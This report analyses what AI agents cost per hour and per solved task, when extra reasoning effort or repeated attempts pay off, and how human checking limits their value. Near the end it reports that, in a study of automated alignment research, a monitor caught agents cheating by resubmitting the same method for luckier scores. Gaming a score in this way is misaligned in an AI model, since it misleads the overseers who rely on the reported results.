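Tasks that take people longer don't always cost more to run with an agent. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a developer, and found only a modest relationship. Of the tasks that experts estimated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour. An agent's price per human hour is therefore an average over tasks whose costs can differ widely, and it may not hold for a particular task.

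### Ord's hourly costs

Time horizons have grown exponentially, but they do not show whether agents are getting cheaper or more expensive relative to people. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this question in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, suggesting that ever larger computing bills might explain some of the growth. If horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple in a year, an hour of work costs the same as before. If the cost grows faster, agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

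Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. He could not use METR's total spending for this because METR runs each model until its results stop improving, and sometimes far longer, to find the best the model can do. METR (2026) distinguishes a model's score at this plateau from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score.

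Ord instead used a METR chart that plots the time horizon a model reaches against the cost of its tokens. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, at about $120 an hour, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise steeply and then flatten.

Ord looked for two points on each curve. At the "sweet spot", the model has its lowest cost per hour of human work. At the "saturation point", the plateau begins, and a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. He acknowledges that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. For three of the models he gives these hourly costs:

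| Model | At the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 for tasks of about 45 minutes | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 for tasks of 1.5 hours, its full horizon |

GPT-5 needed about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, which is about 24 times the cost for less than three times the length. The two-hour task is at the limit of GPT-5's ability, so it fails half the time at that price.

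Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He expected practical uses of agents to fall increasingly far behind METR's trend, because each new model would be too expensive to use at its full horizon until prices came down.

He also acknowledged weaknesses in his data. The chart included only a few models, and OpenAI's looked strangely expensive next to those from Anthropic and xAI. METR seemed to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from that of an older one, o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. If they were a quarter of what the chart shows, GPT-5 would cost $30 an hour on two-hour tasks and o3 about $88 an hour at its full horizon, both cheaper than a person. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the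 cost of a given level of ability falls over time.

### Redwood's reply

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replied in 2026 and estimated a much lower cost from similar data. It used a cost ratio, which is the inference cost of completing a task divided by the cost of a human completing it. At the 50% time horizon, Redwood put this ratio at roughly 3%. If a human earns $120 an hour, an agent would do an hour's worth of human work for about $3.60. Ord's figure for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks is 33 times as high.

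Redwood also found that the ratio had not risen across successive models. The cost per task can still rise a lot as tasks get longer. At a ratio of 3%, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and an eight-hour task costs $28.80, but the wages are also eight times as high. Ord had allowed for costs rising in proportion to task length. He worried that they might rise faster, and Redwood's finding is evidence against that.

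Redwood also looked at the trend in time horizons with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, or just over 3%, which allows an agent $7.50 for a task that would cost $240 in wages. If newer models achieved longer horizons only by spending a larger share of the human cost, the cap would flatten the trend. A cost ratio that stays near 3% from one model to the next implies that much of the growth should remain under the cap.

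METR's own figures also suggest that successful runs are usually cheap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, assumes that a human expert costs $143.61 an hour. At that wage, more than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than 10% of what a person would have cost. These runs cover tasks of all lengths, including many well within the agents' abilities, so the result does not confirm Redwood's 3% figure for tasks at the horizon.

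In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), METR researcher Tom Cunningham argues that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so there are relatively few tasks that an agent can do but only at a higher cost than a person. If he is right, the expensive ends of Ord's curves matter for only a small share of the work.

### Why the two results differ

Ord and Redwood can both be right about the same agent. Suppose it attempts ten tasks, each of which would take a person two hours and cost $240 in wages. It solves four for $5 each and one for $240, and it never solves the other five. To succeed on half of the tasks, it needs a budget of $240 for each, or $120 an hour. But a typical success costs $5, about 2% of the human cost. Ord's high figures are like the $240 because he measures cost at the point where extra spending brings little improvement, while Redwood's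 ratio is closer to the $5.

Redwood's definition also covers only the cost of completing a task, so it leaves out money spent on failed attempts, which can be a large amount. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on the tasks it solved and $664 on those it did not, because a failing agent often keeps working until it runs out of time.

At the 50% time horizon, an agent fails as often as it succeeds. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, Redwood's 3% becomes 6% per success. If they cost 6.6 times as much, as they did for Astra, it becomes about 23%. Even at 23%, an agent would be much cheaper than a person, at least before counting the cost of checking its work.

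The quality of the cost data explains some of the remaining gap, since Ord's highest figures are for the OpenAI models whose prices he doubted. METR also did not design the time horizon to measure cost. METR (2026) notes that the method does not fully specify how much agents or people may spend on a task. It says this matters little while agents stop improving at spending far below the human cost, but becomes important once they keep improving at spending similar to the human cost.

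Redwood has the stronger case on whether hourly costs are rising, because Ord inferred the rise from a correlation across a few models, and some of the most expensive had doubtful prices. But his warning about the plateau still holds. A model's published time horizon can include work that would be cheaper to give to a person, even when the model's average cost is low.

More recent results suggest that the best performance can still be very expensive. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra cost nearly six times as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved 48% of the tasks compared with Sol's 42%. Astra's cost for a solved task was $101, which is cheaper than an engineer paid $150 an hour if the task would take her more than about 40 minutes. Including the failures, Astra cost $838 for each task it solved, or about five and a half hours of the engineer's wages. Caching would reduce both the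 $101 and the $838.

The latest models are also hard to place on METR's scale, because METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model's time horizon is longer than that, neither Ord's method nor Redwood's can reliably price work at the limit of its ability.

### A bill for $1.3 million

In 2026, Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, posted a bill of $1,305,088.81 for 30 days of OpenAI API use, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. His team of three had been running about 100 copies of Codex on OpenClaw, mostly with the model GPT-5.5. OpenAI covered the bill.

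The agents reviewed proposed changes to the code, looked for security holes, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. The Decoder reports that some listened to meetings and started work on features the team discussed. Steinberger wanted to find out how people would build software if the cost of tokens didn't matter, so his bill is not typical. OpenAI estimates that Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 a month per developer, according to Tom's Hardware.

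The bill covered 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests, so the average request used about 79,000 tokens and cost 17 cents. If all 100 agents ran day and night for the month, they ran for 72,000 hours in total, at about $18 an hour. At that rate, each agent made a request every 34 seconds and used 8.4 million tokens an hour. If the agents were idle for part of the month, each hour they ran cost more.

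Steinberger used Codex's fast mode, which by his estimates made the same work cost three or four times as much as in standard mode. He said the bill would have been around $300,000 without fast mode, or about $4.20 per running hour. He also estimated that turning it off would save 70%, which gives about $390,000, or $5.40 an hour.

Even the lower figures are API prices. Tom's Hardware notes that a $200 monthly subscription to Codex covers roughly $5,000 to $6,000 of use at those prices. About 60 subscriptions, costing $12,000 a month in total, would therefore cover the $300,000 of use if OpenAI allowed one team to use that many.

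An agent costs $4.20 an hour and an engineer costs $150, but the $4.20 pays only for running time, however much work the agent gets done. For $300,000, Steinberger could have hired about 12 engineers for a month, or 2,000 hours of engineering. At the slower speed, the agents were worth the price if they did at least one hour of an engineer's work for every 36 hours they ran. At the fast-mode price, they had to do that much in about eight hours, which adds up to the work of 52 engineers over the month.

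The Next Web compares the agents' output to that of a mid-sized engineering team. At these wages, doing the work of a team of 20 would easily justify spending $300,000, but not $1.3 million. The comparison is only an impression. Steinberger described his return on the spending as "pretty high", but neither he nor The Next Web reported how many changes the project accepted or how many hours his team spent supervising the agents.

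## How much reasoning effort and how many attempts to pay for

The user of an agent sets much of its cost in advance by choosing whether the model reasons briefly or for hours, and whether it attempts the same task once or fifty times. More spending usually improves the result, but each extra dollar tends to add less than the one before, so a laboratory needs a rule for when to stop spending.

### Ways to buy a better answer

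The simplest way to use more inference compute on a problem is to raise the reasoning effort, a setting or budget that determines how many tokens a model can use to think before it answers. Extra thinking helps when the model can break a problem into steps and catch its own mistakes, but it helps much less when the model lacks a necessary fact or idea.

A laboratory can also run the agent several times from scratch and keep the best result, provided it can tell which result is best. Software tests can do this for some code, and a proof checker can do it for mathematics written in a formal language. Without such a check, a common approach is to take the most frequent answer. But if an agent gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 45%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

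*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which METR quotes, shows that the benefit of more attempts depends heavily on whether answers can be checked automatically. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousand-fold. Without an automatic check, common methods of picking an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

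A checker also has to be more reliable when correct answers are rarer. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, 95% of the answers that pass are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, only 17% are, and more attempts don't change that percentage.

Several agents can divide a job, but this helps little with a problem that depends on one hard idea. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions a test on open mathematical conjectures in which an agent that could delegate to other agents did no better than a basic one.

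### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A laboratory that stops at its first success needs 1/p attempts on average, so its expected cost per success is

c/p

If an attempt costs $100 and has a 25% chance of success, a success costs $400 on average. Four attempts have a 68% chance of producing at least one success. If the laboratory makes them one after another and stops at the first success, it spends $273 on average. If it starts all four at once, it always spends $400, or $585 per task solved, but it waits only about as long as a single attempt takes.

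The same formula shows whether to pay for more reasoning per attempt or for more attempts. Doubling the cost of an attempt lowers the cost per success only if it more than doubles the chance of success. That cost should include everything the attempt uses, such as the experiment that tests an idea, an example METR gives. Suppose $50 of inference gives a 10% chance of finding a useful change to a training method, and $100 gives an 11% chance. If inference is the only cost, the $50 setting is cheaper per success, at $500 compared with $909. If each attempt also needs a $950 experiment, the $100 setting is cheaper per success, at $9,545 compared with $10,000. Expensive experiments can therefore justify more reasoning per attempt, even when it helps only slightly.

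Neither formula holds when attempts tend to fail together, usually because the agent can solve some problems and can't solve others however often it tries. The table compares two invented sets of problems, at $100 an attempt. In the first, each attempt has a 25% chance of success on every problem. In the second, each attempt has a 50% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Solved, equal chances | Solved, unequal chances | Cost per solved problem, unequal chances |
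|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | $400 |
| 2 | 44% | 38% | $467 |
| 4 | 68% | 47% | $627 |
| 10 | 94% | 50% | $1,201 |

After one attempt at each problem, the two sets look the same. With more attempts, the share of problems solved approaches 100% in the first set, at a steady $400 per solved problem, but levels off at 50% in the second. In a set of 100 problems with unequal chances of being solved, going from four attempts to ten would cost about $30,600 and solve three more problems, at about $10,000 each.

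AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, showed a similar pattern. According to figures that METR quotes, it solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts each and over 30% with a million. If every problem had been equally hard, the share solved would have risen from 15% after 1,000 attempts to 80% after 10,000, and to practically 100% long before a million.

Current models also fail repeatedly on the same tasks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists which puzzles Anthropic's Opus 5 solved at two effort settings, "high" and "max". On 400 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, it failed four at high and the same four plus one more at max, so adding a run at high would have solved only one of the five it failed at max. On 120 harder puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, it failed eleven at high and six at max, including three that it failed at both. If the failures were independent, the expected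 overlap would have been about half a puzzle. A second attempt helped more on this harder set, but less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

### What open mathematical problems cost

FrontierMath Erdős offers unusually detailed public evidence on the cost of repeated attempts at research. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a separate program checks the proof. A wrong proof has almost no chance of passing, so a laboratory can make as many attempts as it likes without paying mathematicians to read the failures.

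But the check makes the agent's job harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI result on another Erdős problem, whose proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on. An agent could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

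Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate.

The run accidentally tested a limit higher than $300, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the software used those of an older model. The failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. The extra spending produced a third solution, in an attempt that cost $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the official score. The whole run cost about $37,000. It would have cost about $20,000 if every attempt had stopped at $300, so getting the third solution took about $17,000 more.

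They then made many more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent settings. These solved two more conjectures and brought the total cost to over $220,000. The cost of an additional solution rose from $10,000 to $17,000, and then to more than $90,000 for each of the last two. These figures are based on five solved conjectures, and the later attempts followed no fixed plan, so another series of attempts could produce quite different costs.

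The repeated attempts also show why the cost rose. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts at it, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. It made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and solved none of them. Overall, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, Astra would have solved about a dozen different conjectures instead of five.

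The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. If Adamczewski and Bloom had known which conjectures Astra could solve, they could have got the five solutions for a few thousand dollars at most. Choosing the right problem can therefore save far more money than choosing the right effort setting, which is one reason good research judgement stays valuable when agents do the rest of the work.

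A plateau can also disappear when a new model arrives. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. AI companies have disclosed little about the compute they used for their mathematical results, so it isn't clear how much of the progress came from better models and how much from larger budgets.

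Other recent work suggests that better models account for much of this progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen and colleagues plotted scores against inference spending. They attribute newer models' gains mainly to solving more tasks, more reliably, rather than to using compute more efficiently, according to a passage quoted by METR. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated cyber attacks and thought both explanations probably applied. Newer models gained more from the first tokens they used, and the more capable ones kept improving where others plateaued. When more attempts no longer improve a laboratory's results, waiting a few months for a better model can be cheaper than buying more attempts.

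### When higher effort costs less

A higher effort setting does not always cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six effort settings on a set of small games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. The score depends on whether the model finishes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize used two harnesses: the standard one, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and another that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

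The set contains 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Dividing the total bills by 55 gives these costs per game:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $905 | 96.7%, $426 |
| Low | 17.5%, $694 | 98.0%, $387 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $874 | 98.4%, $351 |
| High | 54.8%, $740 | 99.9%, $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $678 | 98.4%, $330 |
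| Max | 62.7%, $475 | 98.6%, $315 |

Max effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses. A likely explanation is that a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves, so there are fewer charges for rereading its history. The price of one answer is therefore a poor guide to the price of a finished job. More effort did not always help, however, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort in the standard harness.

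Changing the harness helped more than any change in effort. When the harness preserved its reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting, which was far higher than its score at max in the standard harness and cost less. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used fewer output tokens after the change. A laboratory should therefore check an agent's memory and tools for faults before paying for more thinking or more attempts.

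Even the cheapest result cost far more than paying a human player. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game completed, while Astra cost at least $315. The test can no longer measure much of the benefit of extra reasoning effort for the best models, since ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

Elsewhere, the last steps in effort often add little. Moving from high to max effort raised Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 88.3% to 90.4% and left its score on ARC-AGI-1 unchanged at 97.5%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, figures from OpenAI imply that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.9 at medium effort and 53.6 at its best. In ARC Prize's 2025 results for ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3-pro even scored lower than o3, at nine times the cost per task.

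### When to stop paying

A laboratory should raise effort until the next dollar adds less than a dollar of expected value. Let V be the value of a success, Δp the increase in the chance of success from a higher setting, and Δc its extra cost. The higher setting is worth buying when

V × Δp > Δc

Dividing both sides by Δp gives an equivalent test: the value of a success must exceed Δc/Δp, the cost of each additional success. In this invented example, an agent has four settings:

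| Setting | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2 | 50% | $4 |
| Medium | $4 | 60% | $20 |
| High | $10 | 65% | $120 |
| Max | $40 | 68% | $1,000 |

Suppose the task is a routine bug that an engineer on $150 an hour could fix in 20 minutes. If the agent fails, she fixes it herself, so the agent's success is worth only the $50 of her time that it saves. Medium is then the best setting. Going from high to max costs $1,000 for each additional success, even though the average cost per success at max is only $59.

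Now suppose the task is a research problem worth $50,000 that nobody on the staff can solve. Moving from high to max effort costs $30 and raises the chance of success by three percentage points, which is worth $1,500. Max effort is now clearly worth buying, although it wasn't for the bug and the agent and its prices are the same.

Research results at a frontier laboratory can be worth much more than $50,000. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, a method that saved 0.01% of its compute would save about $4 million a year. Suppose a laboratory spent $220,000 looking for such a method, which is the total cost of the attempts on the Erdős conjectures. The expected savings in the first year would exceed that cost if the search raised the chance of finding a method by more than 5.5 percentage points. Even in some ordinary engineering, a small gain in reliability can justify paying for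 the highest setting if a bug could ruin a $1 million training run.

The same test applies to choosing a model. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) broad index of AI ability, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scores 51, Terra 55 and Sol 59. Sol costs $1.04 per task, Terra about half as much and Luna about a fifth. Each additional point therefore costs roughly 8 cents more per task between Luna and Terra, and 13 cents between Terra and Sol.

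The best budget is easy to calculate when returns follow a regular curve. METR notes that many studies find roughly log-linear returns, so each doubling of spending adds about the same number of points. If the chance of success after spending x dollars is a + b ln x, the next dollar raises that chance by b/x. When success is worth V dollars, that increase is worth bV/x. Spending is worthwhile until this falls to one dollar, at x = bV, so the best budget is proportional to the value of the result. If each doubling adds five percentage points, b is about 0.07, and the laboratory should spend about $3.60 on the $50 bug and $3,600 on the $50,000 problem. The rule stops applying once the curve reaches a plateau, because more spending no longer raises the chance of success.

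Ord's sweet spot, where the hourly cost is lowest, suits a laboratory with many interchangeable tasks, but spending well beyond that point is often right for a single valuable problem.

When a laboratory makes repeated attempts at a problem, it also has to lower its estimate of the chance of success after each failure. Take the earlier set, in which half of the problems are impossible and each attempt at the others has a 50% chance of success. The first attempt at a problem from this set has a 25% chance of success. A failure makes it more likely that the problem is impossible, so the chance falls to 17% for the second attempt and 3% for the fifth. At $100 an attempt, the expected cost per success is $400 on the first attempt, $600 on the second and $3,400 on the fifth. The laboratory should therefore give up on a $500 task after one failure, but try up to eight times for a $50,000 result.

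## Adding the cost of checking, failure and rework

Most of the cost figures so far assume that a laboratory knows at once whether an agent has succeeded. A proof checker makes this nearly true for formal mathematics. In most research, somebody has to read the code, question the results and decide whether to use them, and that person's time can cost more than the agent.

### The cost per accepted result

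Suppose a person would need h hours for a task, at a wage of w dollars an hour. An agent's attempt costs c dollars in inference, and somebody on the same wage spends v hours checking it. The checker accepts the result with probability a. If the laboratory makes independent attempts until it accepts a result, it needs 1/a of them on average, so each accepted result costs

(c + wv) ÷ a

The same result from a person costs wh. The agent is cheaper when (c + wv) ÷ a is less than wh, which rearranges to

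c < w(ah − v)

Here ah is the average number of hours of work an attempt saves, and v is the number of hours it takes to check the attempt. The condition is the same if the laboratory makes only one attempt and gives the task to a person if that attempt fails.

If a task takes a person eight hours and the checker accepts half of an agent's attempts, each attempt saves four hours on average before checking. An hour of checking reduces the saving to three hours, so the laboratory can pay up to $450 per attempt at a wage of $150 an hour, or $1,800 at $600 an hour. The table shows how this limit changes with the checking time.

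| Hours of checking per attempt | Most an attempt can cost, at $150 an hour | Most an attempt can cost, at $600 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $562.50 | $2,250 |
| 1 | $450 | $1,800 |
| 2 | $300 | $1,200 |
| 4 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | −$150 | −$600 |

If checking takes four hours, delegation saves nothing at any wage, even if the agent is free to run. If checking takes five hours, the laboratory loses $150 per attempt at the lower wage and $600 at the higher one. Higher pay makes delegation more valuable only when checking is quick compared with the work. Otherwise, it increases the loss.

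Dividing both sides of the condition by wh gives

c ÷ (wh) < a − v ÷ h

The left side is the inference cost of an attempt as a share of the human cost. If that share is 3%, the figure Redwood estimated for completed tasks, and the checker accepts half of the attempts, using the agent saves money as long as checking takes less than 47% of the time a person would need for the whole task. Halving the price of tokens would raise that limit only to 48.5%, while raising the acceptance rate to 60% at the original token price would raise it to 57%. Once inference is this cheap, improving the agent's work or making it easier to check saves much more than lowering token prices.

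The basic formula treats a failed attempt as worthless, but a person can often repair one. If a repair takes r hours, the limit becomes w(h − v − (1 − a)r). In the eight-hour example with one hour of checking, being able to repair a failed attempt in three hours raises the limit from $450 to $825 at the lower wage.

The cost of checking also depends on who does it. If an agent takes over an eight-hour task from an engineer paid $150 an hour, but only a researcher paid $600 an hour can judge the result, the attempt saves $600 of the engineer's time and uses $600 of the researcher's, so delegating the task gains nothing.

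Automatic tests can make a task worth automating when it would otherwise take too long to check. If a test reliably rejects failed attempts, a person checks only the good ones, and the limit becomes aw(h − v). With four hours of checking, the limit rises from zero to $300 at the lower wage and $1,200 at the higher.

Checkers also miss some errors. Suppose 2% of the results they accept from an agent contain a serious error that a person would not have made, and each error costs $50,000. That adds an average of $1,000 to the cost of each accepted result, or $500 per attempt, which is more than the $450 the laboratory could afford to spend on inference.

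### How often researchers step in

Frontier laboratories have published little about v. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents in the first seven months of the year. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Success rates generally rose over the period.

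OpenAI does not report how long the interventions took, and the cost depends heavily on that. Three corrections of ten minutes each would take half an hour, or about 8% of a six-hour task. If the researcher also needs 20 minutes each time to work out what the agent has been doing, the total is an hour and a half, or 25%.

The figure probably understates the human effort. It leaves out the time researchers spent steering tasks that failed. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Work that is hard to judge is likely to take longer to check.

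### When reviewers can't keep up

Better data on checking comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

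The average developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI, and their main estimate is that it raised a developer's output 1.46-fold. Across the company, pull requests grew 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

People reviewed more pull requests in total than before, but the company closed most of the gap with automated AI review, so people reviewed a smaller share:

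| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how many hours reviewers worked.

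Lighter review caused no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. The merge rate is also a poor estimate of a when reviewers become more lenient, because they accept more work even though it is no better.

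Tokens were cheap for the company compared with people's time. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856, or about $19 per pull request, in April 2026. At $150 an hour, $19 buys less than eight minutes of a reviewer's time, so cutting ten minutes from each review would save more than the company spent on Claude Code.

Public code shows a similar shift away from human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub get no review, and that AI agents review most of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered only open-source AI research code, from 224 organisations. It found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from developers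 who run fleets of agents. Only about half of those developers' pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before they had such tools, so agents explain only part of the gap.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, though reviewers wrote about 9% more comments.

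A shortage of reviewers limits what a laboratory can gain from agents, however cheap they become. In the eight-hour example with one hour of checking, each hour of checking yields four hours' worth of accepted work. A team that can spare 100 hours a week for checking can accept at most 400 hours' worth of agents' work a week. To get more, it has to check faster, accept a larger share of the attempts or accept some work without checking it.

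### Open-ended research

Checking is harder when there is no agreed test of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied this using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data has become less accurate.

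An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two papers without seeing the papers. It had six days, $3,000 for inference and a separate allowance of chips for experiments. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They gave one attempt 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed faulty chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Their research judgement was much weaker. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on a single approach after five. Both agents started with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable, then dropped them after small and inconclusive tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning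 the experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the two questions.

The agents used a little over a third of their inference budget in one run and about 40% in the other, so each paper cost roughly $1,000 to $1,200 in tokens. Kirgis and colleagues write that grading papers this thoroughly takes experts days. Two working days would cost $2,400 at $150 an hour, or $9,600 at $600, so grading each paper probably cost more than producing it.

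Such attempts could still be worth the money despite the two rejections. The papers' authors had worked on their questions for months. If a person would need 500 hours to answer one, then 16 hours of checking is 3.2% of that time, and $1,200 of inference is 1.6% of what the person would cost at $150 an hour. The agent would pay for itself if reviewers accepted about one paper in 20, and an agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row 90% of the time. However, the agents tackled only one question from each paper, so 500 hours may be too high. At 100 hours, they would need to succeed about 24% of the time. Both calculations leave out the cost of chips for experiments.

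An AI reviewer that reliably rejected bad papers would make these attempts much cheaper, because experts would not have to read the failures. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. But neither paper was good, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it recognised quality or simply rejected everything. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts.

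The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The study is therefore better evidence that open-ended research is expensive to check than that agents cannot do it.

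### Research with an automatic score

Opus 4.8 did much better when a computer could score its work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked it to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received scores on several tests of the behaviour.

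The agents reduced all ten behaviours, and the improvements held on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 AI safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in inference, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960 per problem. Training the roughly 150 methods tried on each problem adds another $150, assuming $2 per chip-hour, and scoring them adds somewhat more. A single human idea cost up to $1,200 before testing.

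The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers submitted one idea and could not improve it after seeing results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' score is also the best of about 150, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the method is. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero under rules disqualifying any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest, and suggest that agents should search for promising methods and people should refine them.

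The checks also missed some damage. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. They still passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. A separate monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts produced a winning method.

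People also did much of the checking in advance by choosing the tests and making sure they worked. For each test, they read about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand. Suppose this preparation took 40 hours per problem. At $150 an hour, it would cost $6,000, which is several times the agents' inference bill but only $40 for each of the 150 methods. Preparing a good automatic test is therefore worthwhile when agents will attempt the same problem many times, but much less so when a question comes up only once.

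The two studies used the same model, so its general ability cannot explain why it succeeded in one and failed in the other. The tasks differed in many ways, but an automatic score helps because it cuts the human time per attempt to almost nothing and shows the agent which of its ideas to pursue.

### Which research is cheap to check

Some of the most valuable engineering at a laboratory can be tested automatically. One example is writing kernels, small programs that each carry out one of a model's basic calculations on a chip. A computer can check a new kernel by running it alongside the old one, comparing their outputs and timing both. A laboratory can also test changes meant to make a finished model run faster by measuring its speed and checking whether its answers have got worse. A person may still need to read the code, but only for the few versions that pass.

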